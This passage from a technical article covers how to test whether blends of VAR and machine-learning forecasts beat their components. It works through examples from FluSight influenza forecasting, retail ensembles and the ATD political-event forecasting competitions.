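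The result doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because Smyl's entry also learned across series and averaged several networks. *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* (2020) adapts the design to monthly electricity demand and averages forecasts at three levels, which it credits with reducing the model's variance. Redd and colleagues' faster implementation had a slightly lower average error than Smyl's entry, but it did worse on yearly series, and they left out monthly and quarterly series with fewer than 72 observations, more than a quarter of each kind.

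Smyl's design forecasts each series from its own past. *A Statistics and Deep Learning Hybrid Method for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2021) extends it to several series at once, which brings it closer to a jointly trained VAR and network.

### Evidence for each step up

Any of these methods should have to beat a fixed average on dates that the forecaster did not use to choose or tune it. Each also needs more specific evidence.

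| Step up from a fixed average | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Separate weights by horizon | The estimated weights differ by at least two standard errors, or about 0.4 in the earlier example with 33 independent errors per horizon. For smaller differences, pull them toward a common weight. |
| Discounted or exponential weights | The better model changes for a run of periods, and a discount factor or learning rate chosen on the early part of the record also works on the later part. |
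| Feature-based weights | On series left out of training, they beat an equal average of the pool's better methods. |
| Learned model trained on the VAR's errors | The slope of actual on predicted errors is clearly above one half, and the hybrid beats a blend of the VAR with the same learned model trained on the outcome. |
| Joint training | It beats the two-stage version with the same network, the same training series and the same number of averaged runs. |

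A forecaster with a single 96-week history can't properly test feature-based weights or joint training, and has only 36 one-week-ahead errors for testing the other methods. A fixed blend is the sensible default in that case, unless a known break has clearly changed which model is better.

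## Testing whether the blend beats its components

A fixed average of a VAR and a machine-learning model is a sensible default for a short history, but it can forecast worse than one of its components. To check whether it does, the forecaster has to score the blend and both components on dates that had no influence on the models' settings or the weights. A 96-week history leaves very few such dates.

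### Dividing up 96 weeks

The forecaster first uses weeks 1 to 60 to set the rules for fitting each model, including how to choose lags and when to stop training. In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster then refits both models every week under those rules and forecasts one week ahead. The 18 errors from weeks 61 to 78 are used to set the weights, and the 18 from weeks 79 to 96 are used to calculate the final score.

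At a horizon of four weeks, only 15 errors remain for each. At the end of week 78, the forecaster can calculate errors for weeks 64 to 78, and the first forecast that can use the resulting weights is for week 82. The forecasts for weeks 79 to 81 are excluded because they were made before the weights existed.

All 36 one-week-ahead errors can count toward the final score if the weights are equal. A forecaster who estimates the weights can keep updating them during the scoring period, as long as each forecast uses only errors observed before it was made.

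The test should compare the blend with a no-change forecast and with each of its components. A no-change forecast is harder to beat than it sounds. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs FluSight, a yearly challenge to forecast weekly hospital admissions for influenza. According to its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, a baseline that carried the latest value forward beat nine of the 28 models. But beating the baseline doesn't show that averaging helped, since one component might have beaten it by just as much.

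The comparison that matters is therefore between the blend and its better component. The better component can be defined in two ways, and reporting both takes one extra line. The component with the lower error in weeks 79 to 96 may owe part of its lead to luck, so that comparison is slightly unfair to the blend. The component that looked better at the end of week 78 is the one the forecaster would have used instead of the blend.

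### Data as they stood at each date

Statistical agencies and hospitals revise their figures, so a test on today's version of the data gives the models information that nobody had at the time. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, measured the effect for the 2024/25 flu season by running one of its models on the data available each week and then on the latest version. The revised data improved the score by about 20%, more than most blends gain over their better component.

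Revisions can also distort the comparison between components, because revised data help a model more if it reacts strongly to the latest readings. A forecaster can avoid this by saving a copy of the data every week and testing on those copies. If no archive exists, a rough substitute is to leave out the most recent, heavily revised weeks at each forecast date.

The same rule applies to anything else that became clear only later. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that, in the same season, switching to a second method for the peak weeks alone cut a model's mean absolute error for states from 271 to 212 admissions. The switch required knowing which weeks would be the peak, which the paper acknowledges is easy in a retrospective analysis and much harder in real time.

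### The Diebold-Mariano test

In 1995 Diebold and Mariano proposed a test of whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance would produce. At each date, the forecaster subtracts the blend's squared error from the VAR's, then divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{c,t}^2, \qquad \text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

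Here $T$ is the number of test errors, $h$ is the horizon, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart. A value above about 2 is significant at the 5% level. Any other loss, such as absolute error, can replace squared error.

The test has very little power on a short record. In the earlier example, with error standard deviations of 10 and 12 and a correlation of 0.5, the VAR has an MSE of 100 and the equal-weight blend has an MSE of 91. If the errors are Gaussian and independent over time, $d_t$ has a standard deviation of about 105. With 36 errors, the standard error of the average is about 17, and the expected value of the statistic is only 0.5. The blend would have the higher MSE in about three tests out of ten, even though it is truly better. The forecaster would need about 540 weeks of errors for the expected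 statistic to reach 2.

With 36 errors, the measured improvement has to be about 35 to reach significance, but the true improvement is 9. An insignificant result is therefore no evidence against the blend, and a significant result probably exaggerates the gain.

Overlapping forecasts make matters worse. At a horizon of four weeks, the formula adds three covariances, each estimated from about 30 noisy values. The resulting $\hat V$ can be far too small or even negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by

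$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and compares it with a $t$ distribution. For 33 errors at a horizon of four weeks, the factor is 0.89. This makes false positives less common but can't replace the missing data.

Common shocks affect the forecast errors in many regions at once, so with many regions it is safer to average $d_t$ across them within each week and apply the test to the weekly averages.

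### The encompassing regression

A forecast encompasses another if the other deserves no weight in a blend of the two. The test uses the same regression that estimated the optimal weight earlier, written here in terms of errors:

$$e_{1,t} = \lambda\,(e_{1,t}-e_{2,t}) + \varepsilon_t$$

The VAR encompasses the learned model if $\lambda$ is zero, and the learned model encompasses the VAR if $\lambda$ is one. An estimate clearly different from both values is evidence that each model contributes something.

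In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.32. With 36 independent errors, its standard error is 0.14, so the estimate would typically lie 2.3 standard errors from zero and 4.8 from one. The regression can therefore detect a useful second forecast in a sample where the Diebold-Mariano test would usually find no significant difference in accuracy.

A positive $\lambda$ means only that some positive weight on the learned model would help. An equal average may still do worse than the VAR alone, as it did earlier at an error correlation of 0.75. The weight is also fitted to the test errors, so the apparent improvement is not a fair measure of the blend's accuracy.

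Ordinary standard errors are too small when forecasts overlap. If 33 four-week-ahead errors carry as much information as 15 independent ones, the standard error in the example is about 0.22, but regression software would report 0.15 by default. With the smaller standard error, the estimate of 0.32 would wrongly appear significant. One remedy is to put $d_t = e_{1,t}(e_{1,t}-e_{2,t})$ into the Diebold-Mariano formula, which allows for the overlap. The average of this $d_t$ estimates the numerator of the optimal weight, so it tends to be positive when the learned model's optimal weight is positive.

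### An average of two copies

If the blend beats the learned model, some of the gain may come from averaging alone, as with bagging. Many studies don't check this, although it takes little extra work. The forecaster can train the learned model twice with different random seeds, average the two sets of forecasts and score that average alongside the blend.

In the earlier case of a biased VAR and a variable network, the irreducible error was 20, the network's MSE was 29 and an equal blend's was 24.75. Suppose that half of the network's variance of 9 comes from the seed and half from the training data. Averaging two copies trained with different seeds then lowers the MSE to 26.75, a reduction of 2.25 compared with the blend's 4.25. If 90% of the variance came from the seed, two copies would reach 24.95, and blending with the VAR instead would lower the MSE by only 0.20.

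A stricter version averages forecasts from many copies of the machine-learning model before adding the VAR. As in the earlier bagging example, the VAR then helps less but can still be worth including.

One pair of seeds may score well by chance, so the forecaster should train perhaps five copies and average the scores of the ten possible pairs. Changing the seed has no effect on boosted trees that use no random sampling, or on some pre-trained models. The forecaster can instead pair the trees with others trained on a resampled table, or pair the pre-trained model with a second one. Replacing the VAR with an ARIMA model is another useful control, since it shows whether the blend benefits from the links between series or only from including a linear forecast.

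### Flusion, with members removed one at a time

Flusion, the top model in FluSight's 2023/24 season, is the best-documented example. It averaged boosted trees with an autoregression, and Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored every combination of its members in their paper *Flusion*. The target series, hospital admissions, began in 2020 and contained only one typical flu season by autumn 2023.

The trees avoided this problem because they were also trained on two older measures of influenza, one from a hospital surveillance network and one from doctor visits. They were fitted to all locations together, using 114 inputs such as the week of the season and the recent trend. A second set of trees excluded the inputs that measure the current level of influenza. The autoregression used eight lags of admissions and a Christmas indicator, with the same coefficients for all locations. It was not a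 VAR, because no state's forecast used another state's past admissions.

Each model forecast 23 quantiles for the current week and the next three. A 90% quantile, for example, is a value that the outcome should stay below nine times out of ten. The weighted interval score (WIS) averages a penalty over the $K = 23$ quantiles:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} 2\,\big[\alpha_k \max(z-q_k,0) + (1-\alpha_k)\max(q_k-z,0)\big]$$

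where $z$ is the outcome and $q_k$ the forecast quantile at level $\alpha_k$. If the 90% quantile is 150 admissions and the outcome is 170, the penalty is $2 \times 0.9 \times 20 = 36$. If the outcome is 130, the penalty is only 4, because the outcome should usually fall below that quantile. For the median, the penalty equals the absolute error. Lower scores are better.

Flusion combined its members by averaging their quantiles with equal weights. If the trees' 90% quantile is 140 and the autoregression's is 200, the blend's is 170. The main alternative, a linear pool, averages probabilities. If one model gives 100 admissions a 100% chance and another gives 200 a 100% chance, quantile averaging gives 150 a 100% chance, while the linear pool gives 100 and 200 a 50% chance each. Quantile averaging therefore doesn't widen the forecast when the models disagree. The CDC calculated both kinds of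 average from all teams' forecasts that season, and the two performed very similarly.

The table shows the mean WIS and the mean absolute error of the median forecast (MAE) for states. Ray and colleagues produced these scores after the season by running fixed versions of the models on only the data that had been available each week.

| Forecast | WIS | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Trees + autoregression | 29.9 | 45.3 |
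| All three members (Flusion) | 30.2 | 46.6 |
| Trees | 30.3 | 46.3 |
| Trees + trees without level inputs | 30.4 | 47.1 |
| Trees without level inputs + autoregression | 33.2 | 52.2 |
| Trees without level inputs | 33.9 | 52.6 |
| Trees trained separately for each location | 37.8 | 57.9 |
| Autoregression | 39.5 | 60.0 |
| Trees trained only on hospital admissions | 41.5 | 63.7 |
| No change | 48.5 | 67.9 |

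The blend of trees and autoregression has a WIS 38% below the no-change forecast's and 14% below the average of its two components' scores, but only 1.3% below that of the trees alone.

The choice of training data affected the score far more than blending did. Adding the two older measures improved the trees' score from 41.5 to 30.3, or by 27%. Without them, the trees did worse than the autoregression. Training on all locations together instead of one at a time lowered the score by 20%. When Ray and colleagues left out their corrections for reporting problems in the older measures, the score of the trees alone improved from 30.3 to 29.1, three times the gain from adding the autoregression.

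Removing one model at a time shows how much each contributes to the blend. Flusion's score, where lower is better, rises from 30.2 to 33.2 without the main trees and to 30.4 without the autoregression, but falls to 29.9 without the trees that lack level inputs. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) formally defines this leave-one-out measure and compares it with the Shapley value, which averages a model's contribution over all the groups it could join. The two measures can differ a lot, since a model may help one group and not another. Adding the trees without level inputs to the autoregression alone improved the score by 6.3, but adding them to the blend of main trees and autoregression made it slightly worse.

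The table includes no copies of the same model with different seeds, though seeds would have mattered little because each set of trees was already a median of 100 fits. The nearest substitute is the blend of the two tree models. Adding the second set of trees to the first raised the score by 0.1, while adding the autoregression lowered it by 0.4, even though the autoregression was much the weaker forecaster. The different kind of model therefore helped more than the similar one. But all of these scores come from a single flu season shared by every state, and there was no significance test, so a difference of 0.4 could easily be chance.

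Ray and colleagues did not score an average of the trees and the autoregression. A forecaster with no older measures to borrow would have to choose between those two, with the trees at 41.5 and the autoregression at 39.5. Averaging two forecasts this close in accuracy might help much more than averaging a strong one and a weak one.

### Later flu seasons

In 2023/24, Flusion's real-time forecasts had a weighted interval score of 29.6, clearly better than the 35.5 for the CDC's combination of all teams. Flusion was also the only model that beat the combination when the CDC scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which gives small states more influence.

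In the next season, 2024/25, national admissions had two separate peaks and reached more than twice the previous season's level in February 2025. Delphi names another team's model, PSI-PROF, as the best on the WIS, at 128.6 against 140.8 for the CDC's combination. Rankings can change fast from year to year. InfluPaint, which generates whole epidemic curves, came 24th of 27 on the WIS in 2023/24, but *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) places it among the top models a year later. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found no type of model that consistently beat the others over ten seasons, though the CDC's combination was among the top performers every year.

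Forecasters kept borrowing data after Flusion's first-place finish. Delphi added the same two older measures to the training data of its own autoregression and credited Flusion with the inspiration. Flusion was still among the models in the national forecasts that CDC (2026) published in February 2026.

### Errors that flatter a blend

Setting the weights on the test period is the most obvious error, and it still appears in published work. Domagk, Feistel and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*, forecast 716 weekly series from German and Estonian power grids a year ahead. They averaged 247 combinations of eight statistical models using four methods, which gave 988 blends. Two of the methods set the weights from the models' errors in the test year. This probably did little harm because each model's weight depended on one number averaged over all 716 series,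 but with a single series it could decide the result.

Choosing the best of many blends on the test data is a larger problem in that study. The winner, a median of four models, had a percentage error of 17.68%, which is 3.0% lower than the best single model's 18.22% (the article reports 2.6%). The hundredth-best blend had an error of 18.19%, so the other 888 were at best about level with the single model. A forecaster who had chosen a blend in advance could not have counted on the winner's gain.

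Luck alone can produce gains of this size. If 20 blends are equally accurate and the measured error of each is off by a random 3% or so, the best-scoring one will look about 5.6% better than it is. Blends that share components tend to be off in the same direction, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

FluSight forecasts allow a direct check of whether a winning blend keeps winning. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) weighted the teams' forecasts by their accuracy over the previous two, four or six weeks, measured with the data available at the time. The table gives each version's WIS for national admissions relative to an unweighted median, so values below 1 are improvements.

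| Weighted combination | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At least one weighted version beat the unweighted median every season, but it was a different one each time. The four-week median narrowly performed best in 2022/23 but was 11% worse than the unweighted median the following year. The six-week median performed best in 2023/24 and was then 8% worse. For state forecasts, choosing the previous season's best version would have helped once, by 3%, and hurt once, by 4%. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the unweighted median until one version performs more consistently.

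A single metric can also hide a failure. In the 2023/24 results, one anonymous model had a WIS of 42.6, apparently better than the no-change baseline's 48.5, but it had submitted only 69% of the forecasts. When scores were adjusted for the difficulty of the forecasts each model submitted, its score was 28% worse than the baseline's. Flusion's own table has a milder case, in which the three-member blend was slightly better than the trees alone on WIS but slightly worse on MAE. Forecasters should choose the main metric before the test, based on how people will use the forecasts, and report at least one other.

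Averages over time can mislead in the same way. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* examined what each model added to combinations of flu forecasts and found that a cubic regression did most harm around the peak, when models with flat forecasts did well. Plotting the running total of $d_t$ shows whether a blend's advantage built up steadily or came from a few weeks.

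### What a second model costs

A blend that passes these tests must also be accurate enough to justify its computing time. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) compares the accuracy and computing time of ten models and eight equal-weight averages on two retail datasets. M5 contains daily Walmart sales, of which the study used 28,298 series, and VN1 contains weekly sales of 15,053 products. The study measures point-forecast error as the root mean squared error scaled by that of a no-change forecast, and it evaluates quantile forecasts with a quantile loss closely related to the WIS.

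| Dataset and forecast | Scaled error | Quantile loss | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5: XGBoost alone | 0.755 | 0.258 | 15,417 |
| M5: XGBoost + LightGBM | 0.757 | 0.255 | 59,846 |
| M5: CatBoost + linear regression | 0.814 | 0.230 | 21,797 |
| VN1: simple neural network alone | 1.543 | 2.492 | 962 |
| VN1: simple network + N-BEATS | 1.472 | 2.369 | 2,205 |

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted-tree programs, and N-BEATS is a deeper neural network. On M5, none of the eight averages had a lower point error than XGBoost. The average of the two most accurate models had a slightly higher error and took almost four times as long to compute. On VN1, averaging the two best models lowered the point error by 4.6% but took 2.3 times as long to compute. The models in each pair match the ranking in the final results, so Zanotti appears to have selected them using the test data.

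Ranking by quantile loss instead of point error reverses part of the M5 ranking. The average of CatBoost and linear regression had a point error 8% higher than XGBoost's but a quantile loss 11% lower. A retailer that sets safety stocks from the upper quantiles could reasonably use that average, while one that uses only point forecasts would do better with XGBoost alone.

For a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates that retraining an M5-style average every week would cost about $2.25 million, more than three times as much as a typical single model. Training only once would cut this to about $500,000 and raise the error of the point forecasts by less than 2%, but the quantile forecasts would worsen more.

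A VAR on a short history takes seconds to fit, so computing time hardly matters when it is the second model. But someone has to maintain the extra input series, archive their revisions and notice when one stops arriving. In the earlier example, a 9% lower MSE means a typical miss of 9.5 instead of 10, and the forecaster can decide whether that improvement is worth the extra work.

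## A worked case: forecasting counts of political events

Zong and colleagues argued that a VAR follows trends while a neural network catches sudden changes, and they tested the combination on weekly counts of political events. They published errors for the network, the VAR and a weighted sum of the two, so we can estimate how far the errors cancelled. Two other teams combined forecasts of similar data in very different ways. All three teams reported first places in the same series of competitions.

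### The 2022 challenge

The competitions are part of Algorithms for Threat Detection (ATD), a US research partnership between the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) that funds new methods for analysing large datasets about places and times (NSF, *Algorithms for Threat Detection (ATD)*, 2024). Each year, researchers across the country are invited to compete and have about two and a half months to build a model (Dougherty, *UCF Team Secures Second Place in National Algorithms for Threat Detection Challenge*, 2025).

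The 2022 challenge used GDELT (Global Database of Events, Language and Tone), which records events reported in print, broadcast and web news around the world. Its coding system has 20 event types, from public statements and aid to assault and mass violence. The organisers counted the events of each type in 260 countries and regions each week for 215 weeks between 2014 and 2018. The teams had to forecast all 5,200 resulting series for each of the next four weeks.

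The rolling-origin test began with 100 weeks of history and added one week at a time, which allowed 112 forecast dates. The organisers also held back a second dataset of similar size to score the entries.

The counts differ enormously across series. Afghanistan had 635 public statements in one sample week, while many countries had no events of some types. A method that works well on series with high counts may do badly on those with none.

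### CS-Net with and without a VAR

Zong and colleagues built CS-Net (Cross-Sectional-Net), a network that treats the counts as a three-dimensional block of weeks, regions and event types. Slicing the block at one region gives a table of weeks by event types, and slicing it at one event type gives a table of weeks by regions. The network slides small filters over these tables and learns their values in training. One filter might pick out weeks in which threats and protests rise together. A final layer turns the filters' outputs into forecasts.

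CS-Net was tested in three versions. CS-Net 1 has only the filters and the final layer. CS-Net 2 is a weighted sum of CS-Net 1's forecasts and those of a VAR. CS-Net 3 adds an attention layer, which learns how much to draw on other regions when forecasting a given region.

The published scores come not from the challenge but from a later experiment, in which the models forecast eight weeks ahead instead of four, from windows of 170 weeks. A second experiment used daily visits to 1,400 Wikipedia pages over 500 days, with forecasts four days ahead from windows of 300 days. The table also includes three established neural networks: the temporal fusion transformer (TFT), N-BEATS and DeepAR.

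| Model | Events: MASE | Events: MSE | Wikipedia: MASE | Wikipedia: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone (CS-Net 1) | 1.126 | 73.90 | 0.773 | 785.47 |
| VAR alone | 1.193 | 68.19 | 0.977 | 973.69 |
| Network + VAR (CS-Net 2) | 1.032 | 61.08 | 0.731 | 736.19 |
| Network + VAR + attention (CS-Net 3) | 1.015 | 60.50 | 0.694 | 718.19 |
| TFT | 1.078 | 63.43 | 0.752 | 748.01 |
| N-BEATS | 1.112 | 73.43 | 0.748 | 746.44 |
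| DeepAR | 1.136 | 74.04 | 0.955 | 964.64 |

The blend beat both of its components on both datasets and both metrics. On the event counts, its MSE was 17% below the network's and 10% below the VAR's. On the Wikipedia data, its MSE was 6% below that of the network, the better component there. Adding attention lowered the MSE on the event counts by only a further 1%.

The VAR had a higher MASE than the network on the event counts but a lower MSE, so the network must have made the larger misses. This weakens the claim that networks are better at predicting sudden, drastic changes, because the largest misses usually occur during such changes. The VAR also had a lower MSE on the event counts than every network tested without it except TFT, although Zong and colleagues write that classical models such as VAR "do not show great performance when used alone".

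### How far the errors cancelled

If the blend gave both models equal weights, the disagreement identity yields the mean squared difference between their forecasts, $D$, as four times the gap between the average component MSE and the blend's MSE. The error correlation, calculated without subtracting mean errors, is then

$$\rho = \frac{2\,\text{MSE}_c - \tfrac12(\text{MSE}_1+\text{MSE}_2)}{\sqrt{\text{MSE}_1\,\text{MSE}_2}}$$

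| | Events | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average MSE of the two components | 71.0 | 879.6 |
| MSE of the blend | 61.1 | 736.2 |
| Implied $D$ | 39.9 | 573.6 |
| Gap between the component MSEs | 5.7 | 188.2 |
| Implied error correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Highest correlation at which equal weights beat both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

On the event counts, the two models had almost the same MSE, so averaging them could improve the forecast substantially. On the Wikipedia data, the VAR was much less accurate than the network, and the weighted average beat both by a smaller margin.

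Zong and colleagues don't give the weights, so these correlations are only estimates. If the VAR had a weight of one quarter on the event counts, the implied correlation would be 0.57. If the weights were the same for every series, non-negative and summed to one, the correlation was at most about 0.73 on either dataset. The figures also describe mainly the busiest series, because an error of 100 public statements adds as much to the MSE as 10,000 errors of one event.

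### Would two networks have done as well?

The paper does not include an average of two copies of the network as a control. By the same arithmetic, two copies with an MSE of 73.90 each would match the blend's 61.08 if their errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Their errors would probably be more correlated than that, because copies of one network share their bias, their training data and every unforeseeable shock. Adding the VAR therefore seems to have reduced the error more than averaging two copies of the network would have.

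The Wikipedia result is less convincing, because averaging two training runs of the network would have matched the blend if their errors were correlated at 0.87, which is quite plausible.

Zong and colleagues also did not average the VAR with TFT, the strongest of the rival networks on the event counts. If TFT's errors also had a correlation of 0.72 with the VAR's, an equal average would have had an MSE of about 57, below the full CS-Net's 60.50. With a correlation of 0.84, the average would have matched CS-Net. The VAR may thus explain much of CS-Net's lead, since CS-Net 1, which lacks the VAR, did worse than both TFT and N-BEATS on every measure in the table.

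Zong and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the weights. If they tuned them on the test weeks, the blend would look more accurate than it is. Nor do they explain how they fitted a VAR to 5,200 series. A single VAR with one lag would need 5,201 coefficients per equation, far more than least squares can estimate from 170 weeks. A separate VAR for each region would need only 21, so that is the most likely arrangement, but it could not use events in neighbouring countries.

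The scores come without standard errors or repeated training runs. If the test used only the 215 weeks, 170-week windows allow 38 overlapping eight-week forecasts. Together these cover 45 weeks, or fewer than six separate eight-week periods. Having 5,200 series helps less than it seems to, because one international crisis can move hundreds of them in the same week.

### A factor model, an ARIMA model and a forecast of zero

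Ampadu-Kissi-Owusu and colleagues entered the same challenge without a neural network. They considered a separate VAR for each country less accurate because it ignores links between countries, though they did not include one in their comparison. Their main model keeps each week's counts as a matrix of 260 regions by 20 event types and explains it with a much smaller matrix of factors:

$$X_t = Q_1 F_t Q_2' + E_t, \qquad F_t = A_1 F_{t-1} A_2' + Z_t$$

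Here $X_t$ contains the detrended counts, $F_t$ the factors, and $E_t$ and $Z_t$ the parts the model doesn't explain. $Q_1$ links regions to factors and $Q_2$ links event types to factors, while $A_1$ and $A_2$ relate each week's factors to the previous week's. With a five-by-three factor matrix, for example, the four coefficient matrices would contain 1,394 numbers, compared with about 27 million for a one-lag VAR on all 5,200 series.

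Each trend is an exponentially smoothed average of the counts, with a weight of 0.125 on the latest one, so a count's weight halves about every five weeks. The forecast holds each trend at its latest value and adds the deviations from it that the factor model predicts.

They averaged this with three simpler forecasts: the smoothed trend on its own, an ARIMA model for each series, and a constant forecast of zero. Each method's weight is inversely proportional to its MASE over the last 100 weeks of training data, calculated separately for every series and horizon. All four methods have the same MASE denominator for a given series, so it cancels and the weights are inversely proportional to mean absolute error.

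Including the forecast of zero can make the average more accurate for rare events. If it has a MASE of 0.5 on some series and the other three methods have 1.0 each, its weight is 0.4. Suppose the best possible forecast for that series is 0.5 events a week, and the average of the other three methods is unbiased with a variance of 0.25. The zero forecast has no variance but a squared bias of 0.25. The blend has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.09, so its reducible error is 0.13, about half that of the zero forecast or the average of the other three.

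The zero forecast slightly worsens the blend on busy series, because inverse-error weights are never exactly zero. In a series that stands at 1,000 and typically changes by 125 a week, forecasting zero has a MASE of 8. If the other methods have a MASE of 0.9 and all forecast 1,000, the zero forecast gets a weight of 0.036 and lowers the blend to 964.

A more serious problem is that MASE can reward a forecast of zero that gives an analyst no warning of mass violence.

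Of the component models, ARIMA was the most accurate one week ahead, and the factor model was the most accurate at two to four weeks. The blend had the lowest average error across the four horizons, but the factor model alone was slightly better at the longer ones. From two weeks on, smoothing was nearly as accurate as the factor model. This is expected, because the two forecasts share the same trend and differ only by predicted deviations, which fade with the horizon if the factors are stationary, so averaging them offers little diversification.

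The next table compares the blend with the organisers' baselines on the holdout data. SPEC is an error measure designed for stocks of goods that sell irregularly, and lower is better. The last column gives the number of series on which each method was best.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSE | SPEC | Wins on single series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-model blend | 0.92 | 50.06 | 9,118 | 2,981 |
| TFT | 0.98 | 52.94 | 25,554 | 1,428 |
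| Exponentially weighted average | 1.01 | 53.42 | 2,486 | 694 |
| DeepAR | 1.02 | 54.42 | 15,916 | 406 |
| Croston (for intermittent demand) | 1.02 | 53.68 | 10,574 | 1,107 |
| Last value | 1.06 | 57.51 | 2,091 | 809 |
| N-BEATS | 1.08 | 57.71 | 133,555 | 720 |
| Historical mean | 1.88 | 77.71 | 135,313 | 1,210 |

The blend's MASE was 6% below that of TFT, the best neural baseline. Two of the three neural networks did worse than an exponentially weighted average, and N-BEATS did worse than repeating the last value. Ampadu-Kissi-Owusu and colleagues write that their method won in all categories, but on SPEC it came third, behind two of the simplest methods. On single series, a baseline won about two thirds of the time. The historical mean was by far the worst method overall but had the third-most wins, so no single method suits data this varied.

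### Why 0.92 and 1.015 are not comparable

CS-Net's best MASE was 1.015, against 0.92 for the factor-model blend. The blend's lower error doesn't show that the factor model was better, because CS-Net forecast up to eight weeks ahead in a separate experiment, while the blend forecast four weeks ahead on the holdout data.

The two papers also define MASE differently. Zong and colleagues use the standard version, which scales each series separately. Ampadu-Kissi-Owusu and colleagues add up the absolute errors over all series and divide by the total error of a no-change forecast at the same horizon. Suppose one series typically changes by 200 a week and the forecast misses by 180, while another changes by 1 and the forecast misses by 2. The average of the separate ratios is 1.45, but the pooled ratio is 0.91 because the first series accounts for nearly all of both totals.

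Repeating the last value would score exactly 1 under the pooled formula, but it scores 1.06 on the leaderboard, so the organisers apparently used yet another version. The standard MASE is undefined for series that were zero throughout the training data, and Zong and colleagues don't explain how they scored these series.

The squared errors are even further apart. An RMSE of 50.06 corresponds to an MSE of about 2,506, roughly 41 times CS-Net's. TFT, DeepAR and N-BEATS appear in both papers, and their MSEs differ by factors of 40 to 45. The CS-Net experiment forecast over a longer horizon, which should have made its errors larger, so it must have used different test data, a different scale or a different way of averaging.

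Comparing each entry with TFT avoids some of these problems. CS-Net's MASE was also about 6% below its TFT baseline's, so the two entries look equally good on this rough measure. But the organisers and Zong's team tuned their baselines separately, and DeepAR scored better than N-BEATS on the leaderboard but worse in the CS-Net paper.

### Three claims to first place

Zong and colleagues report that their models came first and second in the challenge's "sprint series". Ampadu-Kissi-Owusu and colleagues report the best performance of all participating methods on the holdout data, though their table omits the other competitors. A third claim comes from the University of Central Florida (UCF), whose *Statistics and Data Science Team Wins Third Consecutive First Place in Competition*, about the 2023 challenge, implies that its team had also won in 2022.

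All three claims may be true if they refer to different stages or measures. The name "sprint series" suggests interim rounds before the final scoring. There was a precedent in 2021, when 16 teams took part. Greer (2021), writing for NGA, congratulated the UCF team both on having one of the "two top performing algorithms" and on finishing first on one city's dataset.

A forecaster would benefit more from knowing whether the entries would have worked well together. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) covers a separate competition, in which 15 teams forecast the escalation of political violence, and found that the best approach would draw on many of the contributions. CS-Net and the factor model use the data so differently that their average might have beaten both, but neither paper tests an average.

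### The 2023 winner reversed the roles

The 2023 challenge covered the same 20 event types in 21 countries around the Middle East, with 6,280 weekly series and a four-hour limit on computing time. Smyth (2023), also of NGA, confirmed the winner in a letter to the UCF team.

Huang and Hampton (2025) describe the winning method in *Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer and Gaussian Process*. It trains a network, a temporal fusion transformer, on all the series together, then corrects the network's forecasts with a statistical model, which is the reverse of the usual order in a residual hybrid. The statistical model is a Gaussian process that predicts the network's error at one place and week from its errors at nearby places and weeks.

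The Gaussian process corrects the network's forecast only when a burst of events seems likely. This happens if last week's count was above the series' own 95th percentile, or if the network's forecast is below about 70% of last week's count. For example, if last week's count was 100 and the network forecasts 50, the correction applies, and a predicted error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale raises the forecast to about 82. Because both conditions depend on last week's count, the correction helps the forecast respond to a burst that has begun rather than anticipate one.

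A second network forecasts very sparse series. It estimates the probability that a series is in a state where no events occur, and the expected count if it is not. If that probability is 0.9 and the expected count is 3, the forecast is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

Huang and Hampton give no scores from the competition. In their own test on 1,940 series from five Middle Eastern countries, with forecasts up to ten weeks ahead, the hybrid's mean absolute error was 21.8, against 106.0 for the TFT alone. That is 79% lower, but the TFT was a very weak baseline. About 93% of the counts in the dataset were zero, and half of the nonzero counts were 3 or less. Always forecasting zero would give a mean absolute error equal to the average count, which on such data would normally be only a few events. Huang and Hampton don't report the error of that forecast, but it might have beaten both models unless the 20 test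 weeks were exceptionally violent.

The hybrid also does better in their simulations. In the first, they trained the Gaussian process on the network's errors from the test period itself. They describe this as a stress test of how much the Gaussian process could correct. In the other two, bursts came every 50 periods and the correction switched on at exactly those times. An indicator variable for every fiftieth period could have captured the same pattern.

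### Bias and variance in the three entries

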